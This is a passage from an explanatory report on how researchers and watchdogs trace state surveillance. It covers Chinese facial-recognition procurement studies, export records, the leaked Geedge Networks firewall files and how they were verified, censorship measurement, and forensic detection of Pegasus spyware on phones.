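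These documents don't necessarily describe a finished system. ChinaFile complains that analysts too often mistake official rhetoric for results, and notes that China's leaders have not built a system that can track anyone, anywhere, at any time.

### Does facial recognition reduce unrest?

Beraja and colleagues used their contract data to study whether unrest leads police to buy facial recognition and whether the purchases reduce later unrest. They found 9,267 events of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 in the GDELT database, and compared prefectures, the administrative level between a province and a county.

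When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much it normally varies), police purchases of facial recognition rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases rose only slightly before the unrest. This timing gives watchdogs a clue to the motive, which the contracts often omit.

It also makes the second question difficult. If police buy AI where they expect trouble, places with more AI may have more unrest even if the technology works. The team therefore used the weather, which affects unrest but which the police can't control. A thunderstorm, for example, can affect whether people turn out. An algorithm searched 18 weather measurements, and combinations of them, for those that best predicted unrest. It could also take into account whether unrest was happening elsewhere in China that day, which was essential because weather alone was a poor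 predictor.

The researchers then checked whether the same favourable conditions produced less unrest in prefectures that had already bought more police AI. In simplified form, their main estimate is

U = 0.92W − 0.01A − 0.23(W × A)

where

- U is the number of unrest events;
- W is how favourable the conditions are to unrest;
- A is the stock of facial recognition that police had bought by the previous quarter.

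Unrest, weather conditions (W) and the stock of AI (A) are all measured in standard deviations from their averages. In a prefecture with an average stock of AI (A = 0), a one-standard-deviation rise in W increases unrest by 0.92. If the stock is one standard deviation higher (A = 1), the same rise in W increases unrest by 0.69, about a quarter less. Where police forces had bought both AI and high-resolution cameras, the effect of the weather fell by more than half. Cameras without AI made no detectable difference.

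The effect is almost entirely on surges. In average conditions (W = 0), the extra AI is associated with only 0.01 standard deviations less unrest. That may be because police buy more AI in places that are prone to unrest, which would hide some of its effect. The estimate is also imprecise. The team reports four versions with different controls for local conditions, of which two are statistically significant at the 5% level and two fall just short.

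Prefectures did not get AI at random, so the result could reflect something else about the police forces that bought it. The team found that AI purchases by other public bodies, such as hospitals, schools and state banks, had no clear effect on unrest, which suggests that the result isn't simply due to modern or well-run local government. Past unrest did not account for the result either, and controlling for police recruitment barely changed it. But a police force that buys facial recognition may also recruit more informers or detain more organisers, and these tests would not rule that out.

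The measure of unrest has weaknesses. By the team's averages, only about a quarter of the events were protests, and the rest were public demands or threats, such as threats of a boycott. The events also come from news reports. If police who identify organisers early also find it easier to keep a protest out of the news, part of the measured fall in unrest could be a fall in reporting. Beraja and colleagues reply that censors generally leave local unrest alone, that counts from Radio Free Asia were similar, and that the result was much the same for more and less sensitive events. These are good reasons to think censorship doesn't explain the whole effect.

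### Digital surveillance and arrests

Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt*, found that an earlier generation of technology led to more repression. The technology came from the Golden Shield Project, a national police programme. Its first phase built population databases, internet monitoring tools and systems that tracked people's identity cards. If a blacklisted petitioner booked a ticket to Beijing, for example, the system alerted the local police, who sent officers to stop the journey. The second phase added street cameras.

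The police ministry introduced the project in stages, so Xu could compare counties that had a working system with counties that didn't have one yet. This method, difference-in-differences, compares how much each group changed, so permanent differences between them don't affect the result. It assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount if neither had a system.

About 40 prefectures had completed the first phase by 2005. Xu found that security spending in their counties then rose by 11.6% relative to other counties. A second method, which controls for each county's spending in the previous year, gave 3.6%. Xu treats the two figures as upper and lower limits. The spending covers local police, prosecutors and courts, so some of it went on ordinary crime. It excludes most of the cost of the surveillance system, which the central government paid.

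For the camera phase, Xu used a US congressional commission's database of political prisoners, which had 4,531 usable records for 2006–2017. The 660 pilot counties each detained about 0.1 more political prisoners a year than other counties. The average was only 0.13, so the number nearly doubled, which comes to roughly 60 more people a year across all the pilot counties.

The database includes only detentions that rights groups heard about, and it must miss a great many, since Kondi puts the number of Uyghurs detained since 2017 in the millions. The comparison still works if the share of cases that goes unrecorded in each county stays roughly constant. It would fail if, for example, the pilot counties gained more activists who could report arrests. But the pilot counties that finished in 2012 had followed almost the same trend as the others until then, which makes this less likely.

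By 2017 the two groups of counties had about the same number of political prisoners again. Xu suggests that police may already have arrested most dissidents, or that people had learned to hide from surveillance, but has no data to test either explanation. Either way, an arrest count would show the pilot counties returning to normal.

### Do the two studies conflict?

Xu found that surveillance increases arrests, and Beraja and colleagues found that it reduces later unrest. These findings are compatible, because police can reduce unrest by arresting the people who would have organised it. A government that had become better at preventive repression could produce both results.

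The findings on staff and money are harder to reconcile. Xu found that security spending rose, whereas Beraja and colleagues found that police forces hired fewer people in the year after they bought AI, and that a larger share of the recruits took desk jobs. Both can be true, because a force can spend more on equipment and skilled staff while recruiting fewer patrol officers. The periods also differ, since Xu's spending data end in 2007, when the national yearbooks stopped, and the AI contracts begin in 2013. Police may have needed more officers to act on the early databases and fewer once software did more of the searching.

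The studies also partly disagree about cameras. Xu's camera programme was followed by more political arrests, but *AI-tocracy* found that cameras reduced unrest only when combined with AI. Cameras might help police find and convict people after a protest without preventing later protests. The counties Xu studied also had the databases from the first phase, so the study doesn't show what cameras do on their own.

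Neither study compares purchases of facial recognition with political arrests, which would be the most direct test. If arrests rose and then fell while unrest stayed low, that would suggest police had moved from detaining organisers to deterring them.

Human staff also make this evidence harder to interpret. An essay for the Social Science Research Council reports that both human and digital surveillance reduce protests in China, but that only human agents make it less likely that a complaint will grow into unrest. These agents know their neighbourhoods and can settle disputes early. Software can also make them work harder, according to research by the sociologist Han Zhang summarised in the Population Studies and Training Center's *Preventing Collective Action Through Digital Surveillance* (2026). Zhang's team studied 51,611 procurement contracts, including purchases of systems that track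 "grid workers", local employees who monitor households and mediate conflicts. The workers carry phones that record their location and must upload live photographs to prove they are on patrol. Cities had fewer protests after they introduced this tracking.

If so, some of the effect in *AI-tocracy* may come from the surveillance of state employees. The contracts it studies include some with smart-city and urban management units, which might buy systems for monitoring residents and systems for monitoring employees from the same firms. A contract for a "smart platform" may not show which kind the unit bought.

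### Counting cameras from the street

Purchase records don't show whether a camera was installed, and some purchases are never published. *Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption* (2026) instead used computer vision, software that recognises objects in pictures, to find surveillance cameras in 8.2 million street-view images from 577,637 places in China. It compared the results with the locations of 136,330 protests and with records of which cities had bought facial recognition.

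Cities with more facial recognition had fewer protests, especially where cameras were dense, but having more cameras was not reliably linked to fewer protests. This fits the results in *AI-tocracy*, even though the camera data come from a completely different source. The pattern is weaker evidence of cause than those results, because cities that buy facial recognition may differ from others in many ways.

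In the most heavily monitored places, the street-level data show fewer protests within 200 metres of the cameras, some signs of extra protests 200 to 400 metres away, and no effect beyond that. Protesters may have moved a short distance away from the cameras, which could explain why the number of cameras makes so little difference.

Street images also miss cameras inside buildings, and they may be out of date or omit streets that no mapping vehicle visited. A larger limitation for research on AI is that they don't show whether a camera feeds a recorder that nobody checks or a server that compares every face with a watchlist. Kondi cites an estimate of 700 million facial recognition cameras in China, or about one for every two people. A street survey could help test the number of cameras, but it couldn't show how many are connected to facial recognition. The researchers still had to rely on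 purchase records for that.

### Following exports

When equipment crosses a border, customs authorities in both countries record its value, origin and destination and give it a code from an international list. The code identifies the type of product but does not indicate its purpose. A camera for a police facial recognition system falls under the same broad heading as cameras for television studios and holiday photographs, so a rise in camera imports is weak evidence of increased surveillance. Records of individual shipments are more useful because they may name the sender and recipient, but many countries keep them confidential.

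Export licences give better evidence of what a product is for. Governments require them for certain sensitive products, and an exporter normally has to identify the final user and the intended use. But the public rarely sees these applications. The EU publishes an annual report on exports of dual-use products, which have both civilian and military uses. Since 2021, EU law has required this report to cover "cyber-surveillance" items separately, with the number of applications by type of item, exporting country and destination, and the decisions on them. A watchdog can use the report to see that a member state approved interception equipment for a particular country, but not which police force wanted it. Even an approved licence doesn't prove that the exporter shipped anything.

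The EU's definition of cyber-surveillance covers products specially designed for covert surveillance through data from information and telecommunication systems. This definition fits phone-interception tools much better than visible street cameras.

Researchers can learn so little from official figures that they have mostly built their own lists of deals. *Global Struggle Over AI Surveillance* (Feldstein, 2022) describes an $18.5 million system that Pakistan bought from the Canadian firm Sandvine to monitor internet traffic. Serbia contracted with Huawei for a surveillance network in Belgrade. Beraja and colleagues started with an earlier Feldstein bibliography of 1,300 sources on 75 countries, then searched news reports and company press releases. They found 176 export deals by the Chinese firms in their data.

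Such a list contains deals that somebody chose to announce or a journalist discovered. A company that equips a city's police may advertise the sale, but one that sells software for reading activists' messages has good reason to keep quiet. Some contracts become known only through leaks. The list is good evidence that a particular sale took place, but a poor basis for saying which countries have the most surveillance.

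### General-purpose chips, cloud services and free models

Much of what a government needs for AI surveillance is ordinary office or computing equipment. Biometric Update's *American companies fed China's growing surveillance network, report shows*, which describes the findings of an Associated Press investigation, reports that US rules allowed companies to sell servers, routers, storage systems and general analytics software to Chinese police agencies and their contractors. Products from Dell, Oracle, Microsoft and others ended up in systems in places such as Xinjiang and Tibet.

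The Nvidia and AMD graphics cards in the Yanqi school's order had the same status. They were below the performance limits in US export controls, so nobody needed a licence to sell them to China. They are consumer cards that most people buy to play games. Comparing a face with a list of students takes little compute, so controls that target the most powerful chips will miss a lot of surveillance equipment, even if they work as intended.

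Purchases of powerful chips are also hard to interpret. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) lists Chinese universities and research institutions that bought restricted American hardware between July 2025 and January 2026. Peking University's Health Science Centre, for example, awarded a contract that included Nvidia networking equipment for a medical AI platform. The equipment may well be for that platform, but it could also process camera footage.

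Researchers can learn more from police tenders than from exporters' paperwork, because police often explain what they want the equipment to do. Haver's *The Role of US Technology in China's Public Security System* uses procurement records and trade exhibition documents to trace American technology to Chinese police.

Cloud services are harder to trace than equipment. An agency can rent computing power on servers in another country, so no chip crosses the border for customs officers to record. Campaign for Uyghurs (2026), an advocacy group, argues that export controls have failed to deal with cloud computing and other digital services that help Chinese companies build surveillance systems. An agency may still publish its cloud contract, but if the contract lists only storage and processing time, it won't show that the agency is using AI.

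Police who run an AI model on their own computers may have no contract for it. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, publishes the weights of its language models for free. Many Chinese police bureaus announced in 2025 that they were using DeepSeek, often for risk prediction, data analysis or sending officers to incidents, according to Ryan and colleagues. In February 2025 police in Weiyuan County, Gansu, posted on WeChat that their system could analyse suspects' movements and the characteristics of vehicles. Outsiders know about these uses because the police publicised them. A bureau that downloaded the same model and said nothing would leave no purchase record except perhaps an order for servers, which it could explain in many other ways.

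Governments still have to pay when no free model is good enough. Ryan and colleagues report that DeepSeek and most commercial models handle Uyghur, Tibetan and other minority languages too poorly for surveillance. Companies have little reason to improve them for such small markets, so the Chinese state is funding the work itself. Watchdogs can find such projects through their funding announcements and research partners, at least until ordinary models improve.

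Outsourcing can also make hidden work more visible. *How the CCP Outsources Surveillance* (2026) describes how Chinese agencies pay private firms to monitor and manipulate online discussion, an industry worth hundreds of millions of dollars a year. An agency that hires a firm may have to publish the contract, but there is no contract to publish if its own staff do the job with a free model. Job advertisements can provide some of the missing evidence. Ryan and colleagues reviewed more than 100 advertisements for online censors in China and concluded that AI does much of the censorship but still depends on people for cultural and political judgement.

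### Can outsiders still read the notices?

All this research depends on access to Chinese websites, which has become harder. In November 2025, Brussee tested all 13,508 official Chinese government websites through home internet connections in 14 places (*Conceptualizing the reverse great firewall*, 2026). About 91% opened normally from Shanghai, but fewer than half did from Europe, the United States and most other places outside China.

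Most of these failures don't look deliberate. Around 40% of requests from abroad timed out, often because of poor network connections deep inside China. The pattern didn't match how politically sensitive the sites were. Brussee estimates that up to about 10% of the sites were deliberately blocking foreign visitors. Anhui province has blocked them consistently since 2022 and the Supreme People's Court since 2023, but practices vary so much between regions that a single national order seems unlikely.

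The Chinese government worries about what outsiders can learn from its documents. In 2022 its cabinet told officials to prevent leaks of state secrets through "data aggregation", which means combining pieces of information that are harmless separately. Researchers do much the same when they analyse 3 million contracts. After the UN human rights office used Chinese government websites in its 2022 report on Xinjiang, the authorities took down several of the documents and later put them back without the sensitive parts. Researchers who had saved copies could see what was missing.

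Brussee didn't test procurement portals separately, so we can't use these figures to work out how many tenders foreigners can no longer access. Outsiders could still get some, since the C4ADS fact sheet includes notices from as late as January 2026. But agencies can also publish less in the first place, and MERICS's *The increasing challenge of obtaining information from Xi's China* reports that the Chinese government has become less willing to share information with the public.

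Company registries may be a less dependable source than tender notices. Qichacha, an important source on who owns Chinese firms, cut off foreign users in 2022 or 2023, and its competitor Aiqicha now tells visitors that it doesn't support access from outside mainland China. Without a registry, a researcher may still find a tender and the winner's name but be unable to tell whether the firm makes facial recognition or belongs to a company under sanctions. China's main academic database, CNKI, also began cutting off foreign universities in April 2023, according to The China Project's *Cut off from China's data and info, overseas academics, analysts get crafty* (2023). This matters because engineers sometimes describe in papers and theses how a police system works. Xu used one such thesis to explain how the Golden Shield monitored the internet.

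Other governments block foreign visitors too. Russia began blocking them on many official sites in 2022, when it was under heavy cyberattack, and some US government and military sites block users in mainland China and Hong Kong. Whatever the motive, a watchdog abroad then needs a connection inside the country or someone there willing to download the documents, possibly at personal risk.

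## Leaked files and how they are checked

Pakistan issued no public tender for the national firewall it began installing in 2023, according to slides presented at the IETF, an organisation that sets internet standards. Outsiders instead learned who the supplier was from leaked internal files of Geedge Networks, a Chinese company that sells equipment for monitoring and blocking internet traffic.

Fang Binxing, often called the father of the Great Firewall, co-founded Geedge in 2018. The Great Firewall is the group of systems China uses to censor the internet. Many of Geedge's engineers came from the MESA Lab, a research group at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and the leak also includes the lab's files.

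### What leaked and who read it

InterSecLab, a digital security laboratory, learned of the files around December 2024 and spent about ten months checking and analysing them with partners, according to Anonymous Network Community's *The Internet Coup* (2025). The partners included Amnesty International, the activist group Justice For Myanmar, the Tor Project (which makes software for anonymous browsing) and journalists in Canada, Germany, Austria and the Netherlands. They published their main findings around 9 September 2025. Two days later Enlace Hacktivista, a hacktivist collective, put the files online.

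The leak comes to about 600 GB, but roughly 500 GB of that is a single archive of software packages, according to Wu's *Geedge & MESA Leak*, so there is less to read than the total suggests. The rest is mostly source code (64 GB) and more than 100,000 internal documents from the company and the laboratory (50 GB). Another 3 GB comes from Geedge's ticketing system, where staff recorded faults and unfinished tasks. These tickets are valuable because engineers wrote them for each other and, unlike the writers of a sales brochure, had little reason to exaggerate what a product could do.

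Geedge's main product, the Tiangou Secure Gateway, sits in telecom companies' data centres. It uses deep packet inspection, which examines the data passing through a network, to work out which sites and apps people are using, and can then block those sites and apps. It looks in particular for virtual private networks (VPNs), which people use to get round censorship by sending their traffic through an encrypted connection to a server elsewhere. A companion product, Cyber Narrator, lets security agencies search the records for VPN users.

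### From capability to harm

The evidence is strongest on what Geedge installed and where. Spreadsheets and network diagrams show its equipment in 26 data centres belonging to 13 telecom companies in Myanmar, according to Justice For Myanmar's *Silk Road of Surveillance* (2025). Only six companies had taken part in 2022. Unlike a purchase contract, the diagrams also show how devices on the fibre-optic cables copy all passing traffic for inspection, and how the resulting records reach two command centres run by the military government.

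In Pakistan, Geedge replaced the Canadian company Sandvine as the firewall's supplier in 2023, according to Amnesty International's *Pakistan* (2025). The evidence for the other two known foreign customers is thinner. Kazakhstan was one of Geedge's first clients, and in Ethiopia the company worked with the telecom operator Safaricom, according to The Globe and Mail's *Leaked files show a Chinese company is exporting the Great Firewall's censorship* (2025). Another national client appears only as "A24". Geedge's codes for Myanmar (M22) and Ethiopia (E21) seem to combine an initial with a year, so this client may be a country whose name begins with A, but the code does not show which one.

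Some of the files also show the equipment in use. The Myanmar documents include screenshots of the interface that the government's cyber security centre used to block VPNs. In April 2024 the system caused problems with the operator Mytel's network links, and government staff came to Mytel's premises to fix them. This incident is better evidence of use than the list in the files of 55 apps to block as a priority, which Geedge could have written before the system worked. Global Voices' *How a Chinese company exports the Great Firewall to autocratic regimes* reports that in Ethiopia the system was for detecting and responding to social unrest.

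There is much less evidence about who was targeted. The Myanmar system can locate a mobile phone user in real time, but *Internet Censorship Tools Exported Along Belt and Road* (Tong and Cai, 2025) found no direct evidence so far that anyone had used Geedge's technology against activists, journalists or dissidents. The features most relevant to preventive repression come from a project in Xinjiang. According to Global Voices, these include a graph of each person's relationships, and alerts when a chosen person enters an area, changes SIM card or makes an international call. The system also maps the locations of a monitored group's members to spot unusual gatherings. Police could use all of these features to stop a protest before it began, but the descriptions don't identify anyone caught this way.

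Researchers had to look outside the Geedge files for evidence of harm. A Pakistani journalist told Amnesty International that after he published a story on corruption, the authorities asked people he had spoken to why he had called them. He now goes months without speaking to his family. His account is good evidence of harm, but nothing in it links that harm to Geedge. Pakistan also has a phone-interception system, built mostly with German and Emirati technology, which Amnesty traced through trade databases.

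In August 2025 the Norwegian broadcaster NRK reported on leaked documents about Telenor, a Norwegian company that used to run a mobile network in Myanmar. After the 2021 coup, Telenor gave the military the traffic data of 1,300 customers or blocked their phones, and 500 of them were at immediate risk of arrest. Justice For Myanmar says people have linked Telenor's data to the arrest and later execution of two pro-democracy activists, Jimmy and Phyo Zeyar Thaw.

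The two leaks differ because the companies had different jobs. Geedge's engineers needed to know which data centre had a fault, while the military had to tell Telenor whose records it wanted. Police files can reveal even more. The Xinjiang Police Files, published by researchers and journalists in 2022, contained photographs of thousands of people, many of them detainees, and internal instructions to shoot those who tried to escape. Satellite images had already shown the camps, but these photographs and instructions could only come from internal records.

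### Are the files genuine?

There is no standard test for whether a leak is authentic. The Intercept (2023) advises journalists to work case by case and compare the data with public information, such as archived web pages, domain registrations and the metadata of documents and images. Metadata is information stored with a file, such as its author and the date it was last changed.

Geedge's source code has a lot of metadata because it is stored in Git, a system that records who made each change and when. Wu points out that many people named in the MESA Lab's own account of its history also appear as contributors to Geedge's code. Git accepts whatever name and date a user enters, so a forger could have copied the names, but they would also have had to invent years of plausible work by dozens of people.

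Outside records support several details in the leak. Tong and Cai note that Geedge had advertised jobs that involved spending three to six months in countries such as Pakistan and Algeria. Trade data show a Chinese state-owned company shipping a particular model of server to a Pakistani firm, and similar-looking servers appear in screenshots from Pakistan, according to the IETF slides. This match is fairly weak because the model is an ordinary one. A company name provides a more specific match. Two loose Word files in the leak are named after "A Hamson", and Amnesty found a Pakistani company called A Hamson Inc in records of Sandvine's shipments.

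A second source gave Justice For Myanmar a draft 2023 contract between Myanmar's communications ministry and an unnamed Chinese company for a "secure web gateway". The public leak contains a file whose name describes a 2023 draft contract for the same ministry and the same kind of system. If these are the same document, the second copy would strongly corroborate the leak if the source got it independently, but would add nothing if both copies came from the same theft.

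Suppliers can confirm a leak by admitting facts they would rather not disclose. The French company Thales acknowledged that Geedge was its client, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Investigation reveals that a Chinese company is allegedly exporting censorship technologies* (2025). Thales had nothing to gain by saying so. But it denied that Geedge's software needed its licensing product to function, while according to the IETF slides, Geedge's machines won't operate without it. The admission therefore confirms that Geedge was a customer, but the importance of Thales's product remains disputed.

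Most companies say less. Amnesty contacted 20, and only two replied to its findings, although two others had answered earlier questions. The owner of ATOM, one of Myanmar's mobile operators, refused to "confirm or deny" that it had third-party systems. Frontiir, a Myanmar internet provider with investment from British, Norwegian and Danish development funds, denied having Geedge hardware on its premises. InterSecLab and Justice For Myanmar concluded from the leaked files that this was false. They are probably right, since the files include an image showing the equipment's location in Frontiir's Yangon data centre, but the files can't be used to prove their own accuracy. An engineer could settle the dispute by visiting the data centre, and the funds are better placed than any watchdog to ask for a visit.

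The best test of the leak used its source code. Ablove, Walker and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the firewall and ran it on their own machines for *Technical Analysis of the Geedge Networks Firewall Source Code Leak*. They then looked for quirks that another programmer would be unlikely to reproduce, such as an unusual way of generating random numbers or of reading certain messages, and found the same ones in the live Great Firewall. A forger would have had to write a working firewall with the same quirks.

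When someone in China looks up the address of a banned website, devices called DNS injectors send back a false answer. *Academics find source code overlaps between Geedge and China's Great Firewall* (Cimpanu, 2026) reports that Geedge's code matched one of the three injectors known to researchers. This partial match is strong evidence that the code is real and that China uses it or something closely related. It doesn't authenticate every Word file in the leak. Somebody who wanted to mislead journalists could slip a few false documents into a genuine archive, so an important claim still needs its own corroboration.

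### Measuring censorship from outside

Network tests can also show whether a government is blocking the websites that leaked files suggest it blocks. OONI, a non-profit project, provides an app that volunteers run on their phones or computers. The app tries to open a list of websites, and OONI compares the results with those from an uncensored connection. If a site works elsewhere but repeatedly fails on the volunteer's connection, somebody is probably blocking it. A single failure is weak evidence, because the site or the connection may have had a problem.

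Volunteers take a risk, since their internet provider can see a phone trying one banned site after another. Censored Planet, a project at the University of Michigan, avoids this risk by sending probes from abroad to servers that already operate in the country and checking for signs of interference on the way. The project can therefore test many countries regularly without asking anyone there for help. But the probes may not take the same route as an ordinary user's traffic, so they can miss blocking on home or mobile connections.

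One such comparison supports the Geedge files, which describe a tool for finding and blocking the servers of Psiphon, an app for getting around censorship. Lantern, which makes a similar app, reports that OONI's data show access to Psiphon in Myanmar was "highly limited" from June 2024 to March 2025. The measurements can't prove that Geedge's equipment did the blocking, but the government was evidently blocking Psiphon by some means.

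These methods detect blocking but not surveillance. Geedge's equipment in Myanmar inspects a copy of the traffic, so a website can load normally while the system records who opened it.

### What the test lists missed

A network test can find a blocked site only if somebody thinks to test it. OONI and Censored Planet use lists from Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto. Volunteers fill these lists with sites that censors are likely to dislike, such as those on human rights, religion or political criticism. Other researchers use Tranco, a ranking of the million most popular websites.

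In *Geedge Cases*, Sheffey, Zohaib and colleagues used the leak to check how much these lists leave out. Their software searched every file it could read, including the text in images, for anything that looked like a domain (a website's name, such as example.com). It found 14,365,453 candidates. Many were file names or other fragments, so the team kept only the 6,915,266 that existed on the internet. They tested these domains, along with the two standard lists, from two cities in China and from Pakistan, Myanmar and Algeria. They tried each domain 25 times to catch intermittent blocking.

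In China, researchers sent DNS queries to addresses where no server existed, so any reply had to come from the censor. In the other countries, they began an encrypted connection, which normally reveals the name of the website, and recorded whether something cut it off. This test is less certain because connections also fail for reasons other than censorship.

| Country | Leaked domains found blocked | Share of these on neither standard list |
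|---|---|---|
| China | 218,339 | 97.0% |
| Pakistan | 113,796 | 87.0% |
| Myanmar | 3,131 | 95.4% |
| Algeria | 299 | 66.2% |

Some domains were blocked in more than one country. Counting each once, the standard lists lacked 298,955 of the blocked domains, or 93.7%.

This doesn't mean that researchers had overlooked 94% of censorship. The leak itself contained only about a quarter of the Citizen Lab entries that were blocked in China and half of the blocked Tranco entries. The count also gives an obscure gambling site the same weight as a national newspaper, and it may include one blocked website several times because the software collected subdomains as well as the main domain. Citizen Lab's short list is still far more efficient for finding political censorship. About 41% of the entries on its China list were blocked there, compared with 3% of the domains from the leak.

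Explicit blocklists were rare in the leaked files because Geedge treated them as customer data, so the leaked domains are not a list of what its customers chose to block. The file with the most blocked domains, 57,362, is labeled with the code for Ethiopia and seems to list sites that people visited, gathered by tapping a network. Sheffey and colleagues couldn't test from Ethiopia, so they know that other countries block these sites but not whether Ethiopia does.

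That file may be more useful as evidence of surveillance. It was in the MESA Lab's code repository, which suggests that records of Ethiopians' browsing had reached a laboratory in China. This fits InterSecLab's finding, reported by Global Voices, that the lab's students received data on the internet users of Geedge's clients. The file doesn't appear to show who visited which site, but somebody had to record traffic to produce it.

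### The cost of using leaks

Leaks arrive late. Geedge tested its system in Myanmar between June and November 2022, and the public saw the files almost three years later. Justice For Myanmar had identified Geedge's role in June 2024, but only the leak revealed the full list of telecom companies. By then, readers could do little about the choices those companies had made in 2022.

Leaks also happen by chance, and tend to come from organisations with poor security or unhappy staff. Watchdogs now know a great deal about Geedge and much less about competitors that may have guarded their files better. Geedge may therefore not be the worst offender, and a country missing from its files may still have such a firewall. The person who takes the files also decides what to release. The Geedge leak contains little about prices or contract terms, according to Tong and Cai, and outsiders can't tell whether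 the company kept those records elsewhere or somebody left them out.

Investigators then have to read all the files. In September 2022 the hacktivist group Guacamaya broke into the email servers of Mexico's defence ministry and released about six terabytes of army emails and attachments, ten times the size of the Geedge leak. Investigators had already found, by examining phones, that somebody infected those of Mexican journalists and rights defenders with Pegasus between 2019 and 2021, but the examinations had not shown who. The emails gave them the "missing key" they needed to identify the army as the user, one of them told The Record (*Internal documents show Mexican army used spyware against civilians*).

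But such findings came out slowly. In *A Case Study in Pivoting*, Fitoz (2026) describes working on the emails in a small team at the University of California, Berkeley, that was investigating the targeting of journalists. Four years after the hack, Fitoz thinks that AI may help, but that non-profits still struggle to find the resources for long investigations.

Lantern has used an AI model to extract findings from the leaked Geedge files, and labels those entries as AI-extracted. One entry describes a system in Pakistan that matches each monitored internet session to a phone number and updates the match about every ten seconds. If a person confirms this in the original documents, it will be important evidence that the firewall can identify individuals. Another entry records an ordinary database setting. A model can produce thousands of entries like these, but someone who knows the subject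 must still decide which ones matter, check them and put the allegations to the companies.

Expertise was scarce even for the Geedge files, which attracted far more attention than most leaks. InterSecLab and its partners had worked on the files for nine months when Wu first wrote about them, but nobody had yet carefully analysed the source code. The team that eventually did so had 17 members and presented its results in August 2026. A local rights group with a leaked police hard drive is unlikely to find that many computer scientists to examine it.

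Security adds to the expense. Wu advises people to open the Geedge files only on an isolated machine with no internet connection, in case they contain malware. Following this advice rules out using a hosted model, and uploading the files would also give the provider a copy of any names and phone numbers in them. A group that wants AI help under these restrictions needs its own hardware and someone to maintain it. In August 2026 a coalition of rights and data organisations launched a cooperative to share this kind of infrastructure, according to HRDAG's *Human Rights Organizations Launch Technology Freedom Cooperative to Protect Critical Data* (2026).

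Publishing leaked files most endangers people who never chose to take part. A police or army file may contain a victim's address or the name of someone who secretly talked to a journalist, and publishing it can expose them to revenge. The Record's *Guacamaya leaks spark debate about militarization, spyware, but no accountability* reported that after the Mexican hack, Amnesty International's Americas director worried about attacks on rights defenders across the region. Sources are also at risk. In July 2025, Myanmar's military government made passing on military secrets punishable by life imprisonment or death.

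## Forensic examination of phones for spyware

A watchdog that suspects spyware can have the victim's phone examined without waiting for a leak. Laboratories such as Citizen Lab and Amnesty International's Security Lab do this work, and few other methods identify individual targets so reliably. But the examination rarely shows which government was responsible, and a phone with no sign of spyware may still have been infected.

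### From a warning to a finding

Stelios Kouloglou, a Greek journalist and member of the European Parliament, sat on the committee that investigated Pegasus and similar spyware in 2022 and 2023. Scott-Railton, Marczak and colleagues at Citizen Lab (2026) found in *Espionage Against the European Parliament* that Pegasus had infected his phone at least twice during that work.

Many investigations begin with a warning from Apple, WhatsApp or another company that has detected signs of spyware targeting the user. Apple sent Kouloglou warnings on three dates between March 2023 and April 2024, but he didn't recall receiving them, and he contacted Citizen Lab only in May 2026. A warning is good evidence that somebody attacked the phone, but it doesn't show whether the attack worked or who was behind it.

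Warnings also arrive late, because companies usually send them in batches, often months after the attack. Kouloglou's first warning came more than four months after the first known infection. Four days after that warning, on 6 March 2023, Pegasus was active on his phone again. The phone was still running iOS 15.5, although Apple had fixed at least part of the flaw in newer versions. He might have prevented the second infection if he had noticed the warning and updated his phone.

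To find out whether an attack worked, a laboratory needs data from the phone, usually a backup or a diagnostic file. These contain system logs, which record details such as which programs used mobile data and when. Kouloglou's logs showed that at 10:16 on 21 October 2022 the phone looked up a Gmail address through HomeKit, Apple's system for controlling household devices. Two minutes later, a Pegasus process (a running program) used mobile data. Scott-Railton and colleagues concluded that the attacker had used a "zero-click" exploit, which takes advantage of a software flaw and requires no action from the owner.

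Researchers recognise signs of Pegasus in these log entries by comparing them with indicators, which are technical details such as process names, email addresses and web domains that they have linked to a particular spyware in earlier cases. Amnesty's Security Lab publishes free software, the Mobile Verification Toolkit, that compares a phone's data with lists of indicators. The results depend on the quality of the lists. If researchers have wrongly linked a harmless process to Pegasus, every phone with that process will seem infected.

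Investigators then compare the accounts and servers used in the attack with those found in other cases. The Gmail address on Kouloglou's phone had also appeared in a 2024 investigation of Pegasus attacks on seven Russian- and Belarusian-speaking journalists and activists living in Europe. Citizen Lab believes that each Pegasus operator had its own addresses at the time, so the same operator probably attacked Kouloglou in 2022. The researchers couldn't tell whether it was also responsible for the 2023 infection.

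Servers can provide similar links. Citizen Lab's director, Ron Deibert, told The Record that the team sometimes scans the internet for computers that respond in a particular way, to find government clients or equipment used in attacks. In Egypt, the team used network measurements to find a Sandvine device that had intercepted a web request from the politician Ahmed Eltantawy and sent it to a site that put spyware on his phone.

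### Which government was responsible?

Scott-Railton and colleagues found no indication that Greece was responsible for infecting Kouloglou's phone, or that it had ever had access to Pegasus. Greece was the obvious suspect because its government was already caught up in a scandal over Predator, another spyware product. On the day of the first infection, Kouloglou was also in a Greek hospital, where Thanasis Koukakis, a journalist who had been targeted with Predator, visited him.

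They didn't name any other government either. Pegasus seems to have been active on the phone in both Greece and Belgium, and NSO Group's licences limit where a customer may spy. The customer therefore probably had permission to infect phones in several EU countries, which shortens the list of suspects but doesn't identify the customer.

Each conclusion in this chain depends on the previous one and adds a new assumption, so it can't be more certain than the previous one. Suppose a laboratory is 98% sure that Pegasus infected a phone. If it did, the laboratory is 90% sure that it has matched the right operator, and if that is also correct, 70% sure which government the operator works for. The laboratory should be about 62% sure that this government infected the phone (0.98 × 0.90 × 0.70). These figures are invented, because laboratories normally describe their confidence in words. Scott-Railton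 and colleagues have "high confidence" in the infection, say they "believe" the operator was the same as in the earlier cases, and do not name the government.

Investigators can more easily identify the government behind spyware when its officers have held the phone. In December 2024 Amnesty International's *Serbia* reported that police and the Security Information Agency (BIA) had installed NoviSpy spyware on phones while their owners were in detention or at police interviews. The SHARE Foundation, a Serbian digital-rights group that took part in the analysis, says NoviSpy was set up to send stolen data to a server whose internet address belonged to the BIA. The owner knew when the police had taken the phone, and the address pointed to a particular agency, so investigators didn't have to guess who was responsible from who had a motive.

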